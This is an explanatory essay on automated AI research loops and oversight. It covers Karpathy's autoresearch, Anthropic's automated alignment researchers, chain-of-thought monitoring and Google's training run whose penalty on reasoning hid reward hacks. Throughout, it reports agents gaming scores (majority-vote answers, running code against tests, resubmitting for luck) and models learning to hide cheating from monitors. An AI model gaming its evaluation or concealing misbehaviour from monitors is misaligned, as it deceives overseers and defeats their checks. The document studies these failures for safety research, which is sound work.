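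Luck can also block real improvements. Suppose the noise in the loss has a standard deviation of 0.001, and a lucky run gave the current version a recorded loss 0.003 below its true average. A change that lowers the average loss by 0.001 then has to score more than 0.002 below its own average to beat that record. This happens only about 2% of the time, so the agent will probably discard the change. Running the current version again would correct its recorded loss.

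### Repeated runs, margins and fresh data

Averaging eight training runs reduces the noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, which makes real gains easier to detect. But if the loop keeps every version that beats the record, changes that do nothing will still produce about six false improvements, though smaller ones, because the calculation above doesn't depend on the size of the noise.

A minimum margin reduces the number of versions that pass by luck. Prime Intellect's target was a loss of 3.28, but its checker required an eight-run average below 3.27859, which made the chance of passing by luck roughly one in a thousand. If an agent submitted 700 versions that each had this chance, an average of 0.7 would pass by luck, and the chance of at least one false pass would be about 50%. A loop that makes more attempts therefore needs a larger margin. But a large margin also rejects small gains,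 which can be most of what the loop finds. Karpathy's 11% gain came from 20 changes, an average of about 0.6% each.

Prime Intellect also fixed the eight seeds, the numbers that determine each run's random choices, so that agents could not pick lucky ones. Over many attempts, an agent might still find a version that happens to suit those seeds. A final check on new seeds would reveal this.

People need fresh test data to find out whether a change suits only the validation text, because repeated runs all use that same text. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, agents have 24 hours for each of 29 tasks and see only their validation scores. The benchmark also scores each new best version on a sealed test. In one run by Claude Fable 5.1, the sealed-test score fell at a point where the best validation score had risen. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gives a clearer example.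 A coding agent tried 34 methods, seeing only their validation errors, and its gains did not carry over to an AI model that the researchers had held back.

A hidden test remains an independent check only while its results don't feed back into the agent's work. If the agent sees the hidden scores and keeps working, it can start fitting its changes to that test too.

### Keeping the score out of the agent's reach

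These precautions are useless if the agent can alter the score. In autoresearch, only a written instruction prevents this. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a programmer's notes on the code, points out that the agent is technically able to remove the time limit or change the evaluation. Karpathy also recommends turning off the coding agent's permission checks. The programmer concludes that the instruction is enough for this setup with Claude, but it might be more likely to fail with a different agent or a longer search.

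Locking prepare.py would not solve the problem, because the agent's own file, train.py, stops the training after five minutes, calls the evaluation and prints the result. An agent could edit train.py to train for ten minutes, or to print an excellent score without training anything. A separate program that the agent cannot edit has to enforce the time limit, load the finished model and calculate the score. The agent must also be unable to read the test data, or it could train the model on the answers.

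The target needs the same protection. If the agent could rewrite program.md, it could replace the goal with an easier one, and even an untampered evaluation would measure progress towards the wrong goal. The overseer also needs a way to undo changes without the agent's help. In autoresearch the agent saves and resets the code, so an agent that kept a bad change could also overwrite the good version. A copy stored elsewhere would preserve it.

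This can happen even if the agent isn't malicious. Across hundreds of attempts, a change that accidentally triggers a bug in the evaluation can look like a discovery, and the ratchet will save it. Some agents do exploit such weaknesses, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did with their research metric. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, some models exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

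For its August experiments, Prime Intellect therefore put the agents in a sandbox. They could edit only their own working directory, they had read-only access to the data, and their only outside connection was to the AI model's provider. A fixed program checked every claimed record. Another AI model inspected each run hourly, and the company turned it off after it had produced hundreds of reports without finding any cheating. The clean reports may reflect the barriers more than the agents' honesty, so they are weak evidence about what the same agents would do in Karpathy's original setup.

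### What the score leaves out

Each step of a ratchet can worsen anything the score doesn't measure. Suppose each of 20 accepted changes makes the model use 2% more memory. Memory use then rises by about 49% (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49), though no single step looks alarming. The score also covers only five minutes of training, so a change that improves it may do harm in a longer run. Karpathy's test on the larger model was a useful check on this.

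Code also tends to become more complicated, because the loop keeps additions that lower the loss only slightly. According to Verdent, Karpathy instructed the agent that a tiny gain is not worth ugly complexity, while deleting code without losing performance is always worthwhile. The agent has to judge what counts as ugly, so this rule is much less reliable than comparing two numbers. Regularly retesting old changes is a better approach. The strongest agents in Prime Intellect's experiments did so without being told to, and Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had contributed to an earlier record after a newer change made them useless.

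A strict ratchet can also get stuck, because it rejects two changes that help only in combination when it tests each one alone. In *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of six research agents on 18 tasks, autoresearch came close to the top but stalled on tasks where most changes failed. Fable 5 got further in the speedrun by testing pairs of changes that helped together, even though each did harm alone.

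Resetting train.py restores only the code. It does not recover the computing time used, restore a file the agent deleted elsewhere or take back data it sent over the internet. People have to prevent such actions by limiting what the agent can access before the run starts. Mistakes would also be harder to undo if each accepted state were a new AI model that helped judge its successor.

### The five questions for autoresearch

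1. **Who writes the target?** The person who writes program.md, along with whoever chose validation loss as the score. Karpathy expects that people will eventually contribute only "on the edges", and even that will be optional.
2. **What measures the output?** A fixed evaluation after five minutes of training. It is cheap and precise, but a single run cannot separate a small gain from luck.
3. **What decides acceptance?** The agent compares two numbers and saves or resets the code itself. Nanochat has a stricter standard for changes to the main project, which must work for models of every depth.
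4. **What can be undone?** Any edit to train.py, provided the earlier versions survive. Removing an old change may mean retesting the later ones that the agent tuned around it.
5. **What is left for people to judge?** Whether a lower loss is what they want, which of the surviving changes to trust, and what the agent may touch while they are asleep.

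## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Karpathy's agent tried to make a language model learn faster. In 2026 Anthropic ran similar loops on *alignment* research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Validation loss is easy to measure, but nobody has a single measure of how well a model is aligned. Anthropic therefore chose problems where at least some of the progress can be measured with a number, and gave them to agents it calls *automated alignment researchers*.

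### A weak teacher for a strong student

The first experiment was about *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a stronger model with labels from a weaker one. It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, with the weak model in the place of the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this setup at OpenAI. It has three steps:

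1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (result − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%. If the student gets 64.6% right, it has recovered 4.6 of a possible 20 points, a PGR of 0.23. A PGR of 0.97 would require 79.4%. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

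A student can outperform its teacher because a large model often already knows how to do the task and mainly needs the labels to show it which task people want. But the student can also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses this risk mathematically and advises against training the student for so long that it starts to fit those mistakes.

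When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. An extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a skill that developers rely on when they train models on human approval.

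Burns and colleagues give two reasons the real problem may be harder. Future models will probably be good at predicting what people would say, so they could easily learn to reproduce human mistakes, whereas today's large models have had little training in imitating small models. Today's training data also includes many examples of people doing these tasks well, but such examples may not exist for superhuman work.

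Another limitation of PGR is that its ceiling requires correct labels, which people won't have for work they cannot check. Researchers can therefore measure PGR only on tasks with known answers, and have to hope that a method that succeeds on those tasks also works on others.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in April 2026, describes how nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for better methods. Each agent had its own sandbox and could post findings to a shared forum, store code outside the sandbox and send its student's predictions to a scoring server. The server kept the correct labels and returned a PGR.

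The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Wen and colleagues prepared three tasks, each with one test similar to the training data and another that was different or harder:

| Task | Training data and similar test | Different or harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two chat replies people prefer | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
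| Say whether a mathematical solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions |
| Say whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

In the main experiment, the agents developed their methods on the chat task. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods on it, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

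The comparison favored the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the researchers' code and were free to invent methods, while the researchers were tuning old ones. The result shows that $18,000 can buy a large improvement on a problem with a good automatic score, but not that an agent is better than a person hour for hour.

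Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and scored 0.68. Another used the teacher's confidence and the student's own predictions to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong. It trained the student on the corrected labels, then repeated the process with the improved student, and scored 0.78.

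The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human one. Prescribing a fixed sequence of research steps made them less successful, because they could no longer run a quick, small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

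### Results on other data and a larger model

The agents could submit as often as they liked, and all their scores came from the same chat tests, so some of the 0.97 score may be due to luck or overfitting. The researchers therefore tried two of the best methods on the other tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still about double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

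The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method works beyond a single dataset, but all these tests used the same two small models. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. They suspect they did a poor job of extracting the larger model's own opinions, which the method relies on.

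Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that scored 0.78. The null result is therefore weak evidence of how the 0.97 method would perform on a production model.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Agents also exploited random variation and the scoring server.

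The researchers wanted to learn how to supervise a model when nobody can check the answers. Running a program is normally an excellent way to judge it, but here doing so defeated that purpose. PGR measures how often the student is right, so a student that learned from a weak teacher can get the same score as one that got the answers another way.

Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and returned to the same tricks. Patches did not solve the problem either, because each one blocked only a trick that the researchers already knew about. The researchers had predicted none of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch.

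Testing on harder problems of the same kind did not reliably expose the shortcuts either, because the patterns that the agents exploited in the training data were often present in the harder problems too. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets instead, where a shortcut may no longer work. For example, picking the most common answer does not help decide which of two chat replies people prefer. The new datasets also showed that the second method failed on coding, although nobody had claimed that this method cheated.

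Testing on new data would not catch every trick. An agent that can run programs will get the right answers on any coding dataset, so someone has to read its method to see that it never used the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified the gamed entries, and concludes that people will have to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger experiment at Anthropic. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

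The researchers had learned from April. Agents now submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and never saw the test examples. Before each training run, one AI monitor read the code for banned shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. Another checked that the code matched a short paper in which the agent had explained its method. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated

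c = (result − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model)

and combined k benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k). This punishes uneven progress. If a method closes 64% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 43%, but the geometric mean is 16%.

The best methods closed these shares of the gap, according to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper:

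| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
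| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the response. The models trained with the agents' methods did better in almost every case. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These results are much stronger than those of the single trial on Sonnet 4.

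The agents also outscored people, though the comparison again gave the agents an advantage. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for addressing one of seven failures, and none could revise an idea after seeing its score. People who could test and adjust their ideas would surely have done better. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but their winning score was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. A method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark or damaged the model's general abilities too much, and for three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero.

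The improvements came with worse instruction-following, which the safety scores did not measure. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly harmed general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following, but it used only 200 instruction-following prompts, so it could miss a drop of about ten points. Chen and colleagues report in their appendices that instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the cases were independent and a rise was as likely as a fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The earlier version described the methods as "preserving general capability", and the later one says "largely preserving".

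### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 training sets, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, closed 72%.

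Anthropic eventually wants each model to help align a stronger successor, and this is closer to that goal than the Qwen experiments were. But the two models were nearly equal in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 was also directly optimizing the audit score used to measure its success. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure, but production training has to cover far more than ten failures. Nobody has tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

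### How much cheating a monitor finds

After the August runs, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported method.

The true rate could be higher, because monitors miss some cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models find cheating in 169 long records of research agents at work. One of the tasks came from Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. A typical record contained 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure combining precision and recall. Claude Opus 4.8, which made the final decision on flagged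 cases in the August study, did worse.

Pointing to the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these scores don't mean that Anthropic's monitor missed a third of the cheating. Li and colleagues had also inserted most of the cheats they used. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its misbehaviour in its reasoning, but a later model might not do so.

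### Designing the evaluations

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The August study gives this some support. In 30 runs, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human researcher's idea to start from, and these runs did about as well as 30 without one. The choice of benchmarks mattered much more. One team that worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it, but the same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

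People who design an evaluation also have to anticipate easy ways for a model to look safe. In a separate week-long run, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version closed far more of the safety gap than the eventual winner, scoring 48 overall against 22, but it also refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and made excessive refusal a reason for rejection. Without that rule, the ratchet would have kept the less helpful version.

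Even a good set of benchmarks may become less informative as agents optimise against it. When Chen and colleagues audited four deception methods from different parts of the ranking, the winner did no better than one from the middle. For prompt injection, the middle method improved results by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. This is too little evidence for a general pattern, but the last part of a search may mostly improve the benchmark scores.

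Agents could take over the design of evaluations too, but they do not yet do it well alone. Li and colleagues asked an agent to build difficult tests of research ability. With no human direction, it built one on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98%. Opus 5 scored 83% on a test about whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, which the agent built with one sentence of human direction, and 66% on a version built with detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources. The unaided result comes from a single run on a topic the agent chose itself, so the size of the benefit from human direction is uncertain. Li and colleagues also expect that benefit to change as models improve.

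Some evaluations are hard for anyone to design. No benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has noticed, or one so rare that tests never trigger it. Other evaluations may take too long to run. If a failure appears only after a model has worked for a day, five agents would need a month to test 150 methods once each, even if training took no time.

Many alignment problems are also fuzzy, so experts may not agree on what a good result is. Anthropic hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge work that has no clear score. But confirming that such an agent judges well would require trustworthy judgements to compare it with, which fuzzy problems lack. Leike, who co-wrote the April paper, says in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's work on hard fuzzy tasks made little progress in 2025. He expects that aligning models people no longer understand will be like trying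 to raise a test score when nobody can inspect the test or be sure it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in such research would go undetected.

The conclusion about evaluations is therefore right for problems like those in the two experiments, where trials that need few resources can replace some human insight. For fuzzy problems, "bottleneck" may be too mild a word, because it implies that enough effort will produce a good evaluation, which nobody has shown.

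### "Alien science"

Anthropic also worries that automated researchers will eventually produce an "alien science", with ideas that people cannot follow or verify. Wen and colleagues call one of the April methods, which scored 0.75, "alien". It favours training examples whose label is common among examples that the student represents similarly internally, and trains the student on the best-scoring half. Perhaps few researchers would have thought of this combination, but people can understand it once somebody explains it.

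Most of the August methods were more conventional. Of those for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an established approach. When the researchers required more novelty, the resulting method did much better in audits for power seeking but worse in those for sycophancy. Alien science is still a forecast. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with those ideas themselves.

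If the forecast comes true, the lack of an explanation will matter more here than it does for Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can rely on that theorem because several proof checkers accepted the proof, but a PGR of 0.97 describes only two models and one set of data. To predict whether the method will work on a more capable model, people need to know why it worked. The researchers could explain why the second method failed on code because they knew it relied on the student's guesses.

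Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work legible. In the August study, each agent similarly had to write its explanation before it knew the result and could not change it afterwards. This prevents an agent from inventing a justification for a lucky score. The monitor can check whether the code does what the paper describes, but not whether the method works for the stated reason. Rewarding legibility could make this worse if agents learned to write explanations that people found convincing.

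### The five questions for automated alignment research

1. **Who writes the target?** Anthropic's researchers, who chose PGR in April and the benchmarks in August. The agents chose the methods.
2. **What measures the output?** A scoring server, then held-out datasets and audits by other AI models. All of them measure behaviour in tests, which may differ from behaviour in use.
3. **What decides acceptance?** In August, the evaluator ranked the methods automatically and rejected those that did obvious damage, and AI monitors could block a method before training. Anthropic still decides whether to use a method on a real product.
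4. **What can be undone?** The researchers can delete a small experimental model at no cost. A flawed method would be much harder to remove once it had shaped a model that was helping to train the next one.
5. **What is left for people to judge?** Which failures to look for, whether a high score came from solving the intended problem, and whether the reason a method worked will still apply to a stronger model.

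## Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning

Anthropic looked for cheating by its automated researchers partly in their written reasoning. Many models now write out such reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Overseers can read it when they cannot judge the answer itself.

Suppose an agent assesses whether a chemical is safe, using more data than any reviewer could read. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether the agent's conclusion is right. But if the agent's written reasoning includes "the third study contradicts this, so leave it out", the reviewer can see that something is wrong.

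### What written reasoning can show

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reports that misbehaving models often reveal their misbehavior in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". According to the paper, a monitor can catch this because models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and on hard tasks they have to. A language model produces each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down and then reads it, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text.

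Written reasoning is a better basis for oversight when a model needs it to do a task than when the model produces it out of habit, because a habit can change during training or when the model has evidence that someone is reading. But a model needs written reasoning only for tasks that are hard for it, and some harmful actions, such as sending a password to the wrong person, take a single step and little reasoning.

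The text can also mislead. A model may settle on an answer immediately and then write a justification for it, or write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. In principle it could give ordinary words private meanings, although models learn from so much human writing that they mostly use words as people do. Researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the written reasoning probably had little effect on the answer.

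An admission in a model's reasoning is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that there is none.

### What happened in Google's training run

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It compares the start and end of the run on three measures:

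- The frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61%. This is a measure of the model's wording.
- Features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. This is a measure of what the model produced.
- The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is a share of the hacks, not of all attempts.

Somebody who looked only at the wording would have concluded that the model had mostly stopped hacking. It is tempting to read the 61% as a fall in the number of hacks that the model openly discussed, but the other figures suggest a much smaller fall. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that hacks increased by 26%, in line with the features in the solutions:

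| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that the model discussed | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks that it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Openly discussed hacks would then have fallen by only about 10%, while undiscussed ones roughly quadrupled. Most of the drop in hacking-related terms would have to have another cause, such as the model writing less about each hack. These numbers are rough because the features are signs of hacking, not a count of hacks.

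In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The penalty may not have caused the extra hacking, since models can also hack more during training as they discover more ways to do it.

Google noticed the problem because it could recognise hacks in the solutions themselves. If that check also missed some silent hacks, the true share was above 36.4%. Overseers of work whose output nobody can judge would have no such check, and might see only the encouraging drop in hacking-related terms.

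### Why training hid the hacks

A penalty of this kind creates a feedback loop:

1. The model attempts a task many times and cheats in some of the attempts.
2. A monitor finds some of the cheating by reading the reasoning, and those attempts lose reward.
3. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, whether the model was honest or cheated without saying so.
4. The monitor reports less cheating, and developers may take this as a sign that the penalty is working.

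Suppose a coding model earns a reward of 1 when its program passes the tests. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, cheating always passes, and the penalty for mentioning a cheat is 0.8. The average rewards are

honest attempt: 0.4

open cheating: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

silent cheating: 1

Without the penalty, open and silent cheating would both earn 1, so the model would gain nothing by hiding its cheating. With the penalty, honesty earns more than open cheating, but silent cheating earns the most. A larger penalty would not help, because it never applies to silent cheating. The penalty could still reduce cheating for a while if the model can only work out how to cheat in writing, but training would then favour any wording that the monitor misses.

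Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported this danger in 2025. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarizes their finding that including a monitor of the model's reasoning in the training reward could suppress the visible evidence faster than the behaviour itself. Google's run adds an unplanned case.

Zhou and Tao's experiments show that a good score from a monitor may mean little once a model has trained against it. They trained a small model on programming tasks where the usual cheat was to write an answer that fitted only the visible test. Because this cheat is available from the start, one of their monitors measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on its answer. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, the median suspicion score was zero, but tests that the model never saw revealed that one run ended with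 16% of attempts cheating and the other with 94%. Models had learned to open with generic planning, which delayed the cheat until after the monitor's early checks.

### Watching without training

A company can use the same monitor without this loop. If the monitor flags an action, software can block it or send it to a person without changing the model's weights. The model gets no reward for hiding its reasoning, so the monitor's reports remain more informative. Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

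The distinction is less clear when people act on what the monitor finds. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers who use written reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may put "evolutionary pressure" on that reasoning over many training runs. The flaws that remain will tend to be ones that models exploit without mentioning them.

Choosing between finished models has a similar effect. Suppose a company trains ten models, five of which cheat, and the monitor detects three of the five. If the company discards those three, the share of models that cheat falls from five in ten to two in seven, but the monitor cannot detect either of the remaining two. If the company keeps retraining until the monitor finds nothing, it has built a ratchet that accepts any model the monitor does not flag.

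Developers should act on what a monitor finds. To keep the monitor informative, they should judge the repair with something else, such as hidden tests or an audit by people who did not see the monitor's score.

### Pressures that remain

A company can make a model's reasoning less readable without ever scoring it directly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good can also change its reasoning. Zhou and Tao cite 2026 work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only the output led models to obscure their reasoning, and the effect carried over to other tasks. If people who rate answers can see the reasoning, their ratings may also reward reasoning that looks harmless.

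Reasoning may also drift away from readable language when the reward depends only on the right result, because the model can earn that reward whether or not people can follow its reasoning. This does not show how much the reasoning of leading models has drifted, and a November 2026 study by OpenAI suggests that more than one part of development affects it.

Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports what affects a model's ability to solve problems without writing its reasoning and its ability to control what its written reasoning contains. Both abilities could make monitoring harder. Some changes to a model's architecture improve the ability to reason without writing, and so does lower *perplexity*, which means the model predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control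 over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so. It still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning. Perplexity is another way to express the validation loss that Karpathy's agent tried to lower. A ratchet that improves this score in a large model could therefore make the model harder to oversee, without any change to the score that would warn people.

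Architecture may already be reducing how much models reason in visible text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning there. draganover cites reporting that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets it take more reasoning steps before it has to write anything, which weakens the argument from necessity.

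Developers can also miss a change because they lack a test for it. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark did not exist yet. In the 2025 position paper, Pachocki and others had asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. Constantin writes that a European Union code of practice now provides for reporting this to the AI Office.

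This matters to OpenAI in practice because it describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains that such an argument would need evidence about what dangerous things a model can do without writing its reasoning. The written reasoning would also have to stay readable, or another model would have to be able to translate it. If models improve at unwritten reasoning, the evidence for an old model may not hold for its successor.

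### Whether to leave reasoning alone

A rule against ever training on a model's reasoning is simple and prevents the most obvious way of spoiling the monitor, but it has drawbacks. It would rule out *process supervision*, which rewards a model for good steps as well as a good result, and which might be most useful for the work that people find hardest to check. Korbak and colleagues think process supervision could make models reason more safely, and say that a large gain in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. The rule would also stop developers from rewarding shorter reasoning, which saves computing time, or from training models to leave out offensive text that users might see.

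The danger depends on whether the reward for reasoning supports the reward for the outcome, has no bearing on it, or conflicts with it, a distinction from work by Kaufmann and colleagues that Zhou and Tao describe. The coding example above is a conflict, because the tests reward cheating while the monitor penalises any mention of it. The best fix is to stop the tests from rewarding cheating. That isn't possible when nobody can recognise a bad result, which is also when a penalty on the reasoning is most tempting and hardest to check.

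Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose training reasoning to be informative without using a monitor's verdict. They sample several pieces of reasoning and answers for the same question, then calculate how much better an answer fits its own reasoning than the group's:

reward = (1 / length of answer) × ln(P(answer given its own reasoning) / average P(answer given each piece of reasoning))

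Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.35) ≈ 0.83. If all four pieces were equally vague, the answer would be equally likely after each, and the reward would be zero. A model could also raise this reward by inventing a private code, so the method penalises changes to the answers that follow from a given piece of reasoning.

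Anwar and colleagues first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete. On difficult science questions, their method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%.

They also tried to repair a small coding model that they had trained to hide its cheating from a monitor. The repair raised the share of cheats the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest attempts. The monitor still missed most of the cheating, so developers should not count on further training to make hidden reasoning visible again.

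The evidence supports a firm rule against penalising a model for mentioning misbehaviour, because the penalty can hide the misbehaviour it is meant to prevent. Other kinds of training on reasoning don't yet warrant so firm a rule, but developers who try them need a measure of behaviour that they don't use in training, and need to check it throughout the run.

### The five questions for written reasoning

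1. **Who writes the target?** The developer, by choosing what earns reward. In Google's run, an accident extended the penalty to text that the company leaves alone as a matter of policy.
2. **What measures the output?** A monitor, often another AI model, reads the reasoning. Only a separate check on behaviour can show whether the monitor still works.
3. **What decides acceptance?** When a company only watches, the monitor can block an action or pass it to a person. In training, the score changes the model's weights automatically, without anyone judging the individual example.
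4. **What can be undone?** A developer can discard a small run or return to an earlier version of the model, if somebody notices the change in time. Further training may restore only part of what the reasoning used to reveal.
5. **What is left for people to judge?** Whether a monitor has gone quiet because the model behaves better, and how much readable reasoning they would give up for a more capable model.

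## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, usually a person, who knows less about it than they do and only has to decide who won. The second system has a reason to point out what the first one left out, whereas a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can only catch what the model writes down.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI proposed using debate to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Suppose a model faces an equally capable opponent, which training rewards for every flaw it can demonstrate in the model's answer. If the opponent demonstrates none, the judge has some reason to believe there are none.

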